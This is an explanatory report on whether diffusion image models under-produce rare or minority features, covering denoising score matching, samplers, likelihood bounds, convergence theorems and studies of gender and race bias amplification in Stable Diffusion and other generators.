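# Why diffusion models under-produce rare and minority features, and what this means for fairness

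## How a diffusion model is trained and how it makes an image

Diffusion models are machine-learning systems that make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015. It stayed obscure until 2019 and 2020, when two other groups showed that it could match the best image generators of the time (Kingma and Gao, *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, 2023). Developers have since used it to build systems for text-to-image generation, speech and 3D shapes.

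*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) reports that diffusion models produce few images with rare features when sampled in the ordinary way. The paper ties this to fairness, since the rare images in a dataset may be the ones that show vulnerable social groups. The model may be faithfully copying a rarity already in its training data, or it may be making rare cases rarer still. Telling these apart requires knowing what training optimises and how the finished model draws an image.

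### Learning a distribution from samples

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. Each such photograph is a point in a space with that many dimensions, where almost every point looks like static. Photographs of faces, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space and are more concentrated in some regions than others. A probability distribution describes this concentration. Its density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around that point.

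A generative model is a program that produces new random draws from a distribution p(x). To generate face photographs, p should be close to the distribution of real face photographs, q(x). Nobody can write q down as a formula, so developers train the model on a dataset, which statisticians treat as a collection of random draws from q. Training adjusts the model until p is close to q, both in what the faces look like and in how often each feature appears. If one face in ten under q wears glasses, a perfect model puts glasses on about one face in ten. A program that only replayed the training photographs would get the proportions right but would be useless, because it could never produce a new face. The model therefore has to spread probability density between and around its training examples, and how it does so depends on the design of the network as well as on the data.

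### Adding noise

Training starts by spoiling the data. Take a clean image x₀ and a noise image ε, in which every number is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. The noised image at step t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The developer fixes the numbers αₜ in advance. They fall from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step, T, when almost nothing of the image remains. When αₜ is 0.5, the image and the noise have equal weight. When it is 0.01, the image is at a tenth of its original strength and the noise is at almost full strength.

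Um and colleagues build this formula up from a chain of small steps. Each step scales down the image's pixel values slightly and adds noise of variance βₜ, and αₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. The formula makes training practical because the program can compute the noisy image at any noise level directly, without simulating the steps in between. This forward process involves no learning.

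### Predicting the noise yields the score

The network receives xₜ and t and returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise that went into the image. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average of

‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

over training images, noise levels and draws of the noise.

The network cannot bring this loss to zero because many different pairs of clean image and noise add up to the same xₜ, and the network receives only the sum. Average squared error is lowest when the prediction is the mean of the possible values, so a perfectly trained network returns the mean noise given xₜ, written E[ε | xₜ].

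That average is, up to a known factor, the score. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noised images, and it points in the direction in which xₜ would have to change for its density to rise fastest:

∇ log q(xₜ) = −E[ε | xₜ] / √(1 − αₜ)

The noised versions of any one clean image form a bell curve centred on √αₜ · x₀. The slope of that curve's log density at xₜ is −ε / √(1 − αₜ), which points straight back at the centre. The density of all noised images is a mixture of these bell curves, one for each clean image. The slope of the mixture's log density is an average of the separate slopes, each weighted by the probability that its clean image was the source of xₜ. Um and colleagues prove that a network with enough capacity reaches its training optimum at exactly this average. This training procedure, called denoising score matching, is convenient because it never requires computing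 the density itself.

### An average of possible images

A classical result, Tweedie's formula, turns the score into an estimate of the clean image:

E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + (1 − αₜ) ∇ log q(xₜ)) / √αₜ

The left-hand side is the posterior mean, which is the average of all clean images that could have produced xₜ, each weighted by its probability given xₜ. When the noise is heavy, almost any image in the dataset could have been the source, so the estimate moves toward the mean of the whole dataset. Um and colleagues regard this tendency as a bias against rare images.

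The posterior mean need not match any image in the dataset. Suppose that an "image" is a single number, +1 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, and that the noised value is exactly 0. Noise is equally likely to turn either number into 0, so the odds stay at nine to one and the posterior mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the same reason, an average of faces is typically a blur. A diffusion model computes such averages repeatedly, but the image it finally produces is not one of them.

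### Running the process backward

To make an image, the program starts from pure noise at step T and works down to step 0. Writing s(xₜ, t) for the network's estimate of the score, one step is

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ + βₜ · s(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · z

where z is fresh noise. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, give the same step in terms of the predicted noise, and leave out z only at the very end. The score term moves the image toward regions of higher density, and the fresh noise scatters it again. Both parts are necessary. Anyone who deleted z and kept the full score term would find the images bunching up in the densest regions.

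A diffusion model can also make images without adding fresh noise along the way. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) describes both the stochastic and deterministic versions in continuous time. The deterministic version drops the added noise and halves the score term to compensate. With the exact score, its images have the same distribution as those of the stochastic version at every noise level. Only the starting noise is random, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

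In the toy case, both samplers produce −1 one time in ten if the score is exact and the steps are fine enough. In the stochastic sampler, the draws of z during sampling determine the result. In the deterministic sampler, the starting value determines it. Starts below about −1.28, the lowest tenth of the bell curve, end at −1, and all others end at +1. So the averaging inside each step does not by itself eliminate the rare value.

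Real networks only approximate the score, which weakens the guarantee that the two samplers produce the same distribution. Song and colleagues therefore treat the samplers as two different models, each with its own distribution. They prove that the two distributions are identical when the network's output is the exact score of some noised distribution and the starting noise matches that distribution's end point.

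Most commercial systems run this process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. They also give the network a text prompt as input, so that it learns the distribution of images for a given text. Developers usually also apply guidance, which alters the score during sampling to push the image closer to the prompt.

### How close the training comes to maximum likelihood

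The likelihood of an image x under a model is the density p(x) that the model assigns to it. Maximum-likelihood training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training data. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution q and the model distribution p, which is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over images drawn from q and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Diffusion models are often called likelihood-trained, but the noise-prediction loss does not contain p(x), so its connection to likelihood needs an argument.

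Song and colleagues supply one. They weight the squared error in the score at each noise level by g(t)², the rate at which the forward process adds noise variance, and prove for the stochastic sampler that

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ weighted loss + a term that does not depend on the network

Training with this weighting lowers an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. For the forward process above, the theorem requires the weight β(t). The usual weight is 1 − αₜ, which turns the squared error in the score into the unweighted squared error in the noise. The two weights differ most at low noise, where 1 − αₜ is close to zero and the usual loss gives errors far less weight than the bound does.

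Kingma and Gao show more generally that the common diffusion losses all integrate the same noise-prediction error over noise levels and differ only in the weight w they give each level. A constant weight gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a standard lower bound on the log-likelihood. Noise prediction under the widely used "cosine" schedule instead gives a weight proportional to √(αₜ(1 − αₜ)), which peaks where image and noise are equally strong. The weight falls to a fifth of its peak where the image contributes a hundred times as much variance as the noise, and to a fiftieth where it contributes ten thousand times as much. The model settles fine detail at these nearly clean levels.

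Their main theorem is that, when the weights never decrease as the noise grows, the loss equals the ELBO on noised copies of the data, averaged over noise levels. Training is then still a form of approximate maximum likelihood, but on noised data. The standard form of flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, meets this condition, but noise prediction with a cosine schedule does not.

With unlimited network capacity and training, the weighting of noise levels would not matter, because the best answer at each level is the exact score, whatever positive weight that level carries. A real network has limited capacity and finite training, so the weighting determines where its errors fall. Developers have also had a reason to depart from the likelihood weighting. When Song and colleagues adopted it, likelihoods improved consistently, but the Fréchet Inception distance, a standard measure of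 how closely generated images resemble real ones, got slightly worse. Diffusion models can fairly be called "likelihood-trained" if the term means that training lowers something close to a bound on the negative log-likelihood, not that it maximises the likelihood itself.

Generative adversarial networks, an older family of models that Shirvani (2026) covers in *Image Generation Models*, train a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. The generator can omit whole kinds of image and still fool the second network. A likelihood loss penalizes such omissions, because it grows without limit as the model's density at any training image falls toward zero.

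### Which image generators of 2026 use diffusion

This report groups flow matching with diffusion. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* describes it as a variant that learns straight paths from noise to image and needs fewer steps, and Kingma and Gao find that it uses the diffusion loss with a different weighting. The main alternative to diffusion is autoregressive generation, in which the model produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

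Among the leading developers, Black Forest Labs is the most open about its method. Its *FLUX 3* (2026) attributes all the model's capabilities, from images to video and sound, to a single flow matching model. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presented the model's successor in December and ranked it above Google's Nano Banana 2.1. The successor presumably has the same design.

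It is less clear whether OpenAI's newer image generators use diffusion. The company's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model, but OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive in an addendum to that model's system card. That generator may also have used diffusion. A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard diagram that leads from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels, and the newsletter Interconnects reported a similar best guess, that a diffusion model finishes the image after an autoregressive first pass. When OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it declined to say whether the system was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, describes the training data but not the architecture.

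Google discloses about as little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card covers Nano Banana 2, the predecessor of Google's current model, and its architecture entry only refers the reader to the underlying language model.

Research on diffusion models therefore applies directly to FLUX and to older systems such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights outsiders can inspect and use in experiments. It is uncertain whether the research applies to the most heavily used generators. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, but nobody outside the company can say how many of those images involve a diffusion step.

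## What "minority" and "under-produced" can mean

In research on image generators, "minority" can mean an image in a low-density region of some distribution, a group with a small share of a dataset, or a group of people at a social disadvantage. These meanings often cover different images, so an argument that moves from one meaning to another needs evidence that both cover the same ones.

### Low density, small share and social disadvantage

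Park and Um formally define a model's minority samples, in the low-density sense, as the images x that it can produce and whose density p(x) is below some small threshold ε. The definition applies to single images and doesn't involve groups or even people. Park and Um used a density estimate from a large vision network to rank pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Of the 25 rarest, 21 showed birds or planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. A different way of estimating density produced a list spread over many classes.

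In the small-share sense, a minority is a group that makes up a small part of the dataset. *Inclusive GAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines minority subgroups using the labels in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. People with eyeglasses appear in 6% of the images and bald people in 2%. Hats appear in about 5%, according to the table of label frequencies in *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018).

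International law has no agreed definition of "minority" in the social sense, according to *Who Are Minorities?* from the United Nations System Staff College. The text describes minorities as typically "non-dominant" in economic, political, social or cultural life.

Density and share come apart because a group's share is its density multiplied by the volume it occupies. Suppose that a collection holds 5% passport photographs, which all look much alike, and 95% holiday snapshots, which vary enormously. Let the passport photographs fill a region of volume 1 and the snapshots a region of volume 100, each evenly. The densities are

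passport photographs: 0.05 / 1 = 0.05

snapshots: 0.95 / 100 = 0.0095

The passport photographs, though the smaller group, are more than five times as dense as the snapshots. With a density threshold of 0.02, every snapshot is a minority sample and no passport photograph is. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly produces a passport photograph only one time in twenty. Steering the model toward low density would make passport photographs even rarer.

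A small share does not imply social disadvantage either. Um and colleagues describe eyeglasses and hats as famous minority attributes of CelebA, but neither marks a disadvantaged group, and eyeglasses are rare mainly in photographs of celebrities. Reuben and Elgaddal (2021) report in *QuickStats* that 25.3% of children aged 2 to 17 in the United States wore glasses or contact lenses in 2019. Men are the smaller group in CelebA, where about 58% of images show women, according to *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023).

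Women are about half of the population, but their share of a dataset depends on where its images come from. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the people in a collection of 400 million captioned web images, classing 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mostly unclear. The imbalance can be much larger for particular occupations. Women are a minority by share in pictures of engineers, a majority in CelebA, and socially disadvantaged in many settings regardless of their share of the pictures.

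The link Um and colleagues draw between rare images and vulnerable groups may hold in a given dataset, but the definition of density doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to check each dataset.

### Three claims about a shortfall

The statement that a model makes too few images of some group is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the model makes few such images because its training data contain few. It may mean that the group's share of the output is smaller than its share of the data, which is the only one of these cases that is amplification. Or it may mean that the group's share of the output is smaller than its share of the population, or smaller than justice requires. A model that copied its data perfectly could still make few images of a group because the data contain few, and the group's share of the output could also be smaller than its share of the population.

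Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, write these comparisons as differences between three probabilities: the share of an attribute in the generated images, its share in the data, and its share in some ideal reference distribution. Their definitions imply that

P(generated) − P(ideal) = [P(data) − P(ideal)] + [P(generated) − P(data)]

If the ideal share is 50%, the data share 30% and the generated share 20%, the total shortfall is 30 percentage points. The data account for 20 of them and the model for 10. The model's contribution is the data share minus the generated share, so people who disagree about the ideal share can still agree on how much the model has added to the shortfall.

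In a two-way split, under-producing a group relative to the training data amplifies the imbalance only if that group was already the smaller one. If women made up 58% of the training images and 54% of the generated ones, for example, the model would under-produce women, but the imbalance would shrink.

### Measuring the shift without prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested for such a shift in a simple setting, without text prompts or guidance. They trained diffusion models on CelebA and on a set of fashion photographs, and generated 10,000 images at each of several points in training. They used the same classifier to label the generated images and a held-out set of real ones, so that its errors would affect both.

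For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, hats, baldness and being male, the share in the CelebA model's output differed from the share in the real images by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that come in degrees, such as youth or a big nose, the average difference was at least 3.25 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger differences to the classifier. Many faces lie close to its line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in how the generated faces look moves many of them across it, whereas few faces are borderline cases for eyeglasses.

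This is fairly direct evidence against strong amplification for the features that the minority-sampling literature uses as examples. The evidence is weaker for very rare features, because the 0.71 points are an average of absolute differences. A loss of that size would remove about a tenth of the faces with eyeglasses but a third of the bald ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the small shifts may not carry over to other datasets or to models that take prompts.

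### Stable Diffusion against labour statistics

Most of the public argument has been about models that take prompts. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. They assigned gender and race using CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space and that Stable Diffusion also uses to process prompts. They averaged the CLIP representations of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, then gave each generated face the label of the group with the nearest average. They compared the results with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

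The method classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US workforce. It classed every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as female. It classed most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white, although the share of white people is higher among real cooks than among real chefs. The race comparisons are rough because the method sorted every face into white, Black or Asian, while the workers in the statistics reported their own race.

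Bianchi and colleagues call this "stereotype amplification", meaning the exaggeration of real-world correlations. They did not examine the training images. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that a comparison with real-world statistics cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its data or replicated it. If 99% of the web's captioned pictures of software developers showed white people, a model that reproduced its data perfectly would give the same result. The difference affects the remedy, because a model's developer would correct a replicated bias by changing the data, and a bias the model added by changing training or sampling.

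The cooks and chefs also show that whether a group is "few in the data" has to be judged separately for each prompt. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight text-to-image models, argues that if scarcity were the whole explanation, a group that is rare in the data would be under-represented in every context. Instead, the models associate groups with particular contexts, so overall scarcity can't be the full explanation. The data may still be the source, as *BiasIG* itself concludes, since the captions and images can contain the same stereotypes.

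Later comparisons with population figures have given mixed results. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared five newer models with the US workforce. The models almost always exaggerated the male majority in occupations where most workers are men, but where most workers are women, Stable Diffusion models more often reduced the female majority than increased it. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared another set of five models, including DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev, with German employment statistics and found no increase in gender bias, though the occupations could be matched only roughly to the official categories.

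Models can differ in which group they under-produce. When *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight models on neutral faces, four produced more than 60% men and two produced more than 80% women. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found in November that Google's Imagen 4 Fast under-produced Black people relative to their US census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. These results all use the population baseline, so none of them measures amplification.

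### Stable Diffusion against its own training data

Stable Diffusion made the other comparison possible because its training images, from the LAION collection, were public. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, chose 62 occupations and four prompt templates and generated 500 images for each combination. On the training side they took 500 random images per occupation whose captions contained the occupation's name. They measured amplification for each occupation as

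A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the data. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that leaned toward men in one set and toward women in the other.

Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4 of the model, which looks like strong evidence of amplification.

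Captions explain much of the gap between the share of women in the training images and in the model's output. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had an explicit gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of those showing men. The test prompts deliberately contained no such words. A text-to-image model learns which images go with which text, so the relevant training images for the prompt "engineer" are those whose captions also lack gender words. Only 10% of those images showed women, the same share as in the output. Among engineer images whose captions did include gender words, 40% showed women, which raised the overall share to 25%.

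Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions closer to the prompts. They removed captions with gender words, picked the 500 captions per occupation worded most like the prompt, or did both.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
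| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

The two corrections together remove about two-thirds of the apparent effect. The remaining effect is a statistically significant 8.72 points for the prompt "A portrait photo of", but for "A photo of the face of" it is 1.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A further experiment used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the average fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's effect, because many of the captions specified a gender and the model followed the instruction 98% of the time. On captions without gender words, the average was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the fairest single estimate of what the model adds when the prompts match the training captions.

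One objection is that users do not write prompts the way captions are written. Someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women from a model whose training pictures of engineers contain 25%, whatever the reason for the gap. Seshadri and colleagues accept this and suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. Their correction helps explain where the shortfall comes from but does not show that it is harmless.

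*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the uncorrected figure, a drop from 25% to 10%, as its example of amplification. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites Seshadri and colleagues for the claim that training amplifies biases beyond their level in the training data, which is close to the opposite of their main finding.

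Girrbach and colleagues carried out the largest later test of how data and output are related. They generated 742,000 images for 3,710 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For each category word, they compared the share of women in the output with the share in LAION-400M images whose captions contained the word. A straight-line fit from the data share accounted for about 64% of the variance in the output share.

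This confirms that the data largely determine the direction of each word's bias, but it does not measure amplification, because a straight line would fit perfectly even if the model doubled every imbalance in its data. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the unexplained third to indirect associations between words, nonlinear effects of the data, or amplification by the model, but their method cannot separate these. They also could not answer the question for race, because too few captions containing these words came with pictures of non-white people.

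## Whether likelihood training itself favours the majority

Um and colleagues argue that a diffusion model favours common images because of the way it learns to remove noise. If that were right, even a perfectly trained model would produce rare cases less often than they appear in its training data. Kim, Wi and colleagues, including Um, repeat the claim in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026), where they describe the noise-prediction loss as "inherently biased towards these majority modes" (modes are clusters of similar data points).

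### The argument from biased denoising

The argument begins with the average that a network with enough capacity learns as its score. Um and colleagues' Proposition 1 states it for every noise level t:

s*(xₜ, t) = E[ ∇ log q(xₜ | x₀) | xₜ ]

The output that minimises the loss for a noisy image xₜ is the average of the clean images x₀ that could have produced it. A large enough network can give every noisy image its own output, so the loss can be minimised separately for each one, and the average has the lowest expected squared error.

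Common images contribute most to the posterior mean because they have most of the probability. Under heavy noise, their weights are close to their shares of the dataset, so the posterior mean moves toward the dataset mean.

Um and colleagues demonstrate this on faces. They took CelebA photographs, some with common features and others with rare ones, added noise up to 90% of the way through the forward process, and estimated each clean image in a single step with Tweedie's formula. The estimates of common-looking faces kept structural properties such as pose and gender, while those of rare-looking faces had common features in place of the unusual ones. The paper shows only a handful of pictures and doesn't count how often this happens, but the same result follows from the mathematics.

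Um and colleagues conclude that the denoiser is biased toward the majority, which they call a critical downside for fairness. They say diffusion models have an "inherent preference" for majority samples. Their steering method, minority guidance, is meant to counteract this preference.

The premises are true, and so is the conclusion about the denoiser, if "biased" means that its estimate from a heavily noised rare image looks like a common image. The problem is the inference from these estimates to the images the model finally generates.

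A smaller problem is that the argument uses "majority" in two senses. Um and colleagues define minority samples by low density, but when noise is heavy, a group's weight in the average depends on its share of the data. In the earlier example of dense passport photographs and widely varying holiday snapshots, every snapshot is a minority sample by density, yet snapshots make up 95% of the collection and would dominate the average.

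### A two-value example

Suppose that the clean data are single numbers, +2 with probability 0.95 and −2 with probability 0.05. Noise turns a clean value x₀ into x = x₀ + σε, where ε comes from the standard bell curve and σ sets the strength of the noise. (This version leaves the clean value at full strength instead of shrinking it, which changes only the scale.) Now take a noisy value of exactly −2, right on top of the rare clean value. Bayes' rule gives

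P(x₀ = −2 | x = −2) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · e^(−8/σ²))

The exponential penalises +2 for being 4 away from the noisy value. When the noise is strong, a distance of 4 is common, so the penalty is mild and +2 is still more likely because of its 95% share.

| Noise strength σ | Probability that the clean value was −2 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 99.4% | −1.97 |

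At σ = 4, the best estimate of the clean value is close to +2, even though the noisy value is exactly −2. This is a small-scale version of the CelebA demonstration. By σ = 1, the pull toward the majority has almost disappeared.

The estimate at σ = 4 is correct. When noise of that strength produces a value very near −2, the clean value was +2 in 92% of cases. A denoiser that treated the two clean values as equally common would put the probability of −2 at 62% instead of 8%. But that denoiser would be exact for a different dataset, one in which half of the values are −2, and a sampler that used it at every noise level would return −2 half of the time. The model represents the rarity of −2 through its pull toward the majority at high noise.

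### Why exact sampling still returns 5%

The noisy value −2 is only one of many. Averaging over all noisy values, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

∫ P(x₀ = −2 | x) q(x) dx = P(x₀ = −2) = 0.05

By the law of total probability, the probability that a noisy value started as −2, averaged over all noisy values, equals the true share of −2 values at every noise level. At σ = 4, this probability averages only 11% for noisy values that did start as −2 and 4.7% for those that started as +2. The second group is nineteen times as large, so the overall average is 5%.

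Suppose 50 of 1,000 clean values are −2 and the other 950 are +2. We add noise with σ = 4 to each, then replace each noisy value with a clean value drawn according to the probabilities of −2 and +2 given that noisy value. About 44 of the 50 rare values become +2 and about 44 of the 950 common values become −2, so the number of −2 values stays at about 50.

With the exact score and fine enough steps, the stochastic sampler produces each class as often as its probability given the noisy image. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, describes a way to check this. The experimenter pauses generation at a half-finished image, restarts it from there many times with fresh noise, and counts how often each class comes out. With the exact score, a sampler restarted from x = −2 at σ = 4 would end at −2 in 8% of runs and at +2 in 92%.

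Khilar ran this check on EDM, an NVIDIA model trained on CIFAR-10. The test used 320 images, each paused at 12 noise levels and restarted 12 times from each pause, for 46,080 restarts in all. Khilar compared the results with probabilities from a classifier trained on noised real images. A straight-line fit between them had a slope between 0.96 and 1.11 at every noise level, where 1 would mean agreement on average. Some disagreement remained around the noise level at which the model settles on a class, and Khilar could not tell whether the model or the classifier caused it. Still, this is good evidence that a real network comes close to drawing from the right probabilities rather than favouring one class.

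The score does favour the majority at high noise. Khilar finds that, for a mixture with shares of 75% and 25%, the density at first has a single peak, which becomes the majority class as the noise falls, and the minority's peak appears later and suddenly. With shares of 95% and 5%, as in the two-value example, the second peak appears only when σ drops below about 1.1, whereas with equal shares it would appear at σ = 2. Until then, the score at every point leads toward the one peak near +2. Exact sampling still brings 5% of the values to −2. In the deterministic sampler, these values start so far on the negative side that the score does not draw them into the majority before the second peak forms.

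Um and colleagues state that diffusion sampling guarantees that generated images "respect the (clean) data distribution", and that this makes the sampler majority-oriented when the data have many common images and few rare ones. This, rather than biased denoising, is the correct explanation. A faithful model makes common images often because they are common in the data, which fully explains the majority orientation without any bias in the denoiser.

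Kim and colleagues make a slightly different argument, that the loss emphasises the images that occur most frequently. This is true in the sense that a kind of image that makes up 5% of the training data supplies 5% of the terms in the average. As with the weighting of noise levels, this makes no difference to a network with unlimited capacity. A real network has to trade accuracy on some images against accuracy on others, and may well be less accurate on rare ones. That would be a learning error, which better training could reduce, rather than a bias built into the objective.

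### The likelihood cost of missing a group

The connection to likelihood is a reason to expect good coverage of rare groups. Song and colleagues bound the forward KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which averages over the data. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the model's output, so it contains no term for data that the model never produces.

In the two-value example, let the model return −2 with probability b. Then

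KL(q ‖ p) = 0.95 · ln(0.95 / (1 − b)) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / b)

and the two divergences behave very differently as b shrinks:

| Share of −2 in the output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 0.1% | 0.148 | 0.046 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.051 |

A model fitted by reverse KL could drop −2 altogether with a loss of 0.051, whereas under forward KL the loss would be infinite. Minimising forward KL therefore forces the model to put some probability wherever the data have any, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls "mode covering".

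The difference between forward and reverse KL matters most when the model is too small to fit everything. According to *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018), reverse KL then leads to a narrow distribution around a few modes, while forward KL leads to a broad one spread across the modes. A likelihood-trained model that is too small should therefore tend to spread its probability too widely rather than concentrate it on the majority. By contrast, *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) lists poor mode coverage as a weakness of generative adversarial networks.

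But the forward KL penalty is steep only when a group's share is near zero. Halving the share of −2 raises forward KL by 0.010. For any small group, halving its share adds roughly a fifth of that share, or about 0.0002 for a group that makes up one image in a thousand. Forward KL therefore strongly discourages a group's complete disappearance but only weakly discourages under-production. The usual noise-prediction loss also weights the noise levels differently from the likelihood bound, so even the strong penalty on disappearance applies only approximately to models trained with that loss.

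### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A second line of theory deals directly with the images the sampler produces. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) bounds the total variation distance between the generated distribution and the data distribution. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. If it is 0.01, a group's share of the output can differ from its share of the data by at most one percentage point.

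Up to a constant factor, their bound for the stochastic sampler is

TV(p, q) ≲ √KL(q ‖ γ) · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh) · √T + ε√T

The first term arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, with distribution γ, rather than from fully noised data. It shrinks exponentially with T, the length of the noising process. The middle term is the error from taking steps of finite size h. It grows with the number of dimensions d, the typical size m of the data points, and L, which limits how sharply the score can change between nearby points. In the last term, ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned score.

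With the exact score, ε is zero, so a long enough noising process and small enough steps make the whole bound arbitrarily small. Every group's share of the generated images then approaches its share of the data, so averaging over clean images does not by itself create a majority bias.

The theorem also covers data with several separate clusters, which is the case that matters here. *Forward-Evolution Error Analysis and Adaptive Design for Matrix-Valued Diffusion Models* (2026) traces how such guarantees developed. Lee and colleagues gave the first guarantee with polynomial complexity in 2022, but it required a condition called a log-Sobolev inequality. Chen and colleagues explain that this condition rules out data with many well-separated modes. They removed it, and later work tightened the dependence on dimension.

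Photographs probably lie on or near a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and the total variation bound fails on such a surface. Chen and colleagues therefore stop the sampler slightly early and compare its output with very lightly noised data. This does not distort group shares, because noising preserves the weights of a mixture, as Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. If 5% of the clean images belong to a group, then 5% of the noised images are noised members of that group.

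In *Optimal Convergence Analysis of DDPM for General Distributions*, Jiao, Zhou and Li (2025) prove a sharper bound that covers forward KL as well as total variation. For many common distributions, including Gaussian mixtures, the error in their bound from using finitely many steps is proportional to √d divided by the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

These results describe how errors shrink, and they guarantee little about any particular image generator. For a 256 by 256 pixel colour photograph, √d is about 443. With 1,000 steps and the logarithmic factor included, the step term in Jiao and colleagues' bound is at least 21 times an unspecified constant. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this size unless that constant is tiny. Real samplers presumably do far better than the worst case.

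The guarantees also assume an accurate score. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) describes them as "inherently conditional" on it. Newer work such as *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) also bounds the error of learning the score from a finite dataset, but for a kernel-based estimator built for the proof, not the kind of neural network developers train.

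### How a small total error can erase a small group

If someone did establish a total variation of 0.02 for a model of CelebA faces, that would be an excellent result by most standards. But the model could still produce no bald people, since they make up only 2% of the dataset.

A bound on forward KL does a little better. *TMPO* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, under which a divergence of at most δ keeps the probability of each outcome within √(δ/2) of its target. For δ = 0.01 that is about seven percentage points, so the inequality doesn't rule out a 5% group disappearing entirely. Applying the KL formula directly to the group shares gives a tighter bound, because the divergence between them can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions. With δ = 0.01, a 5% group can shrink to about half its size. A group of one in a thousand can shrink by a factor of about 60,000, so in practice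 it would almost never appear.

The score error ε in the theorems is also an average over noised data, so errors near rare images count only in proportion to how often those images occur. Chen and colleagues remark that we shouldn't expect an accurate score estimate where the true density is very low, because there are few or no training examples there. A network can therefore have a low average error and still be inaccurate near rare images.

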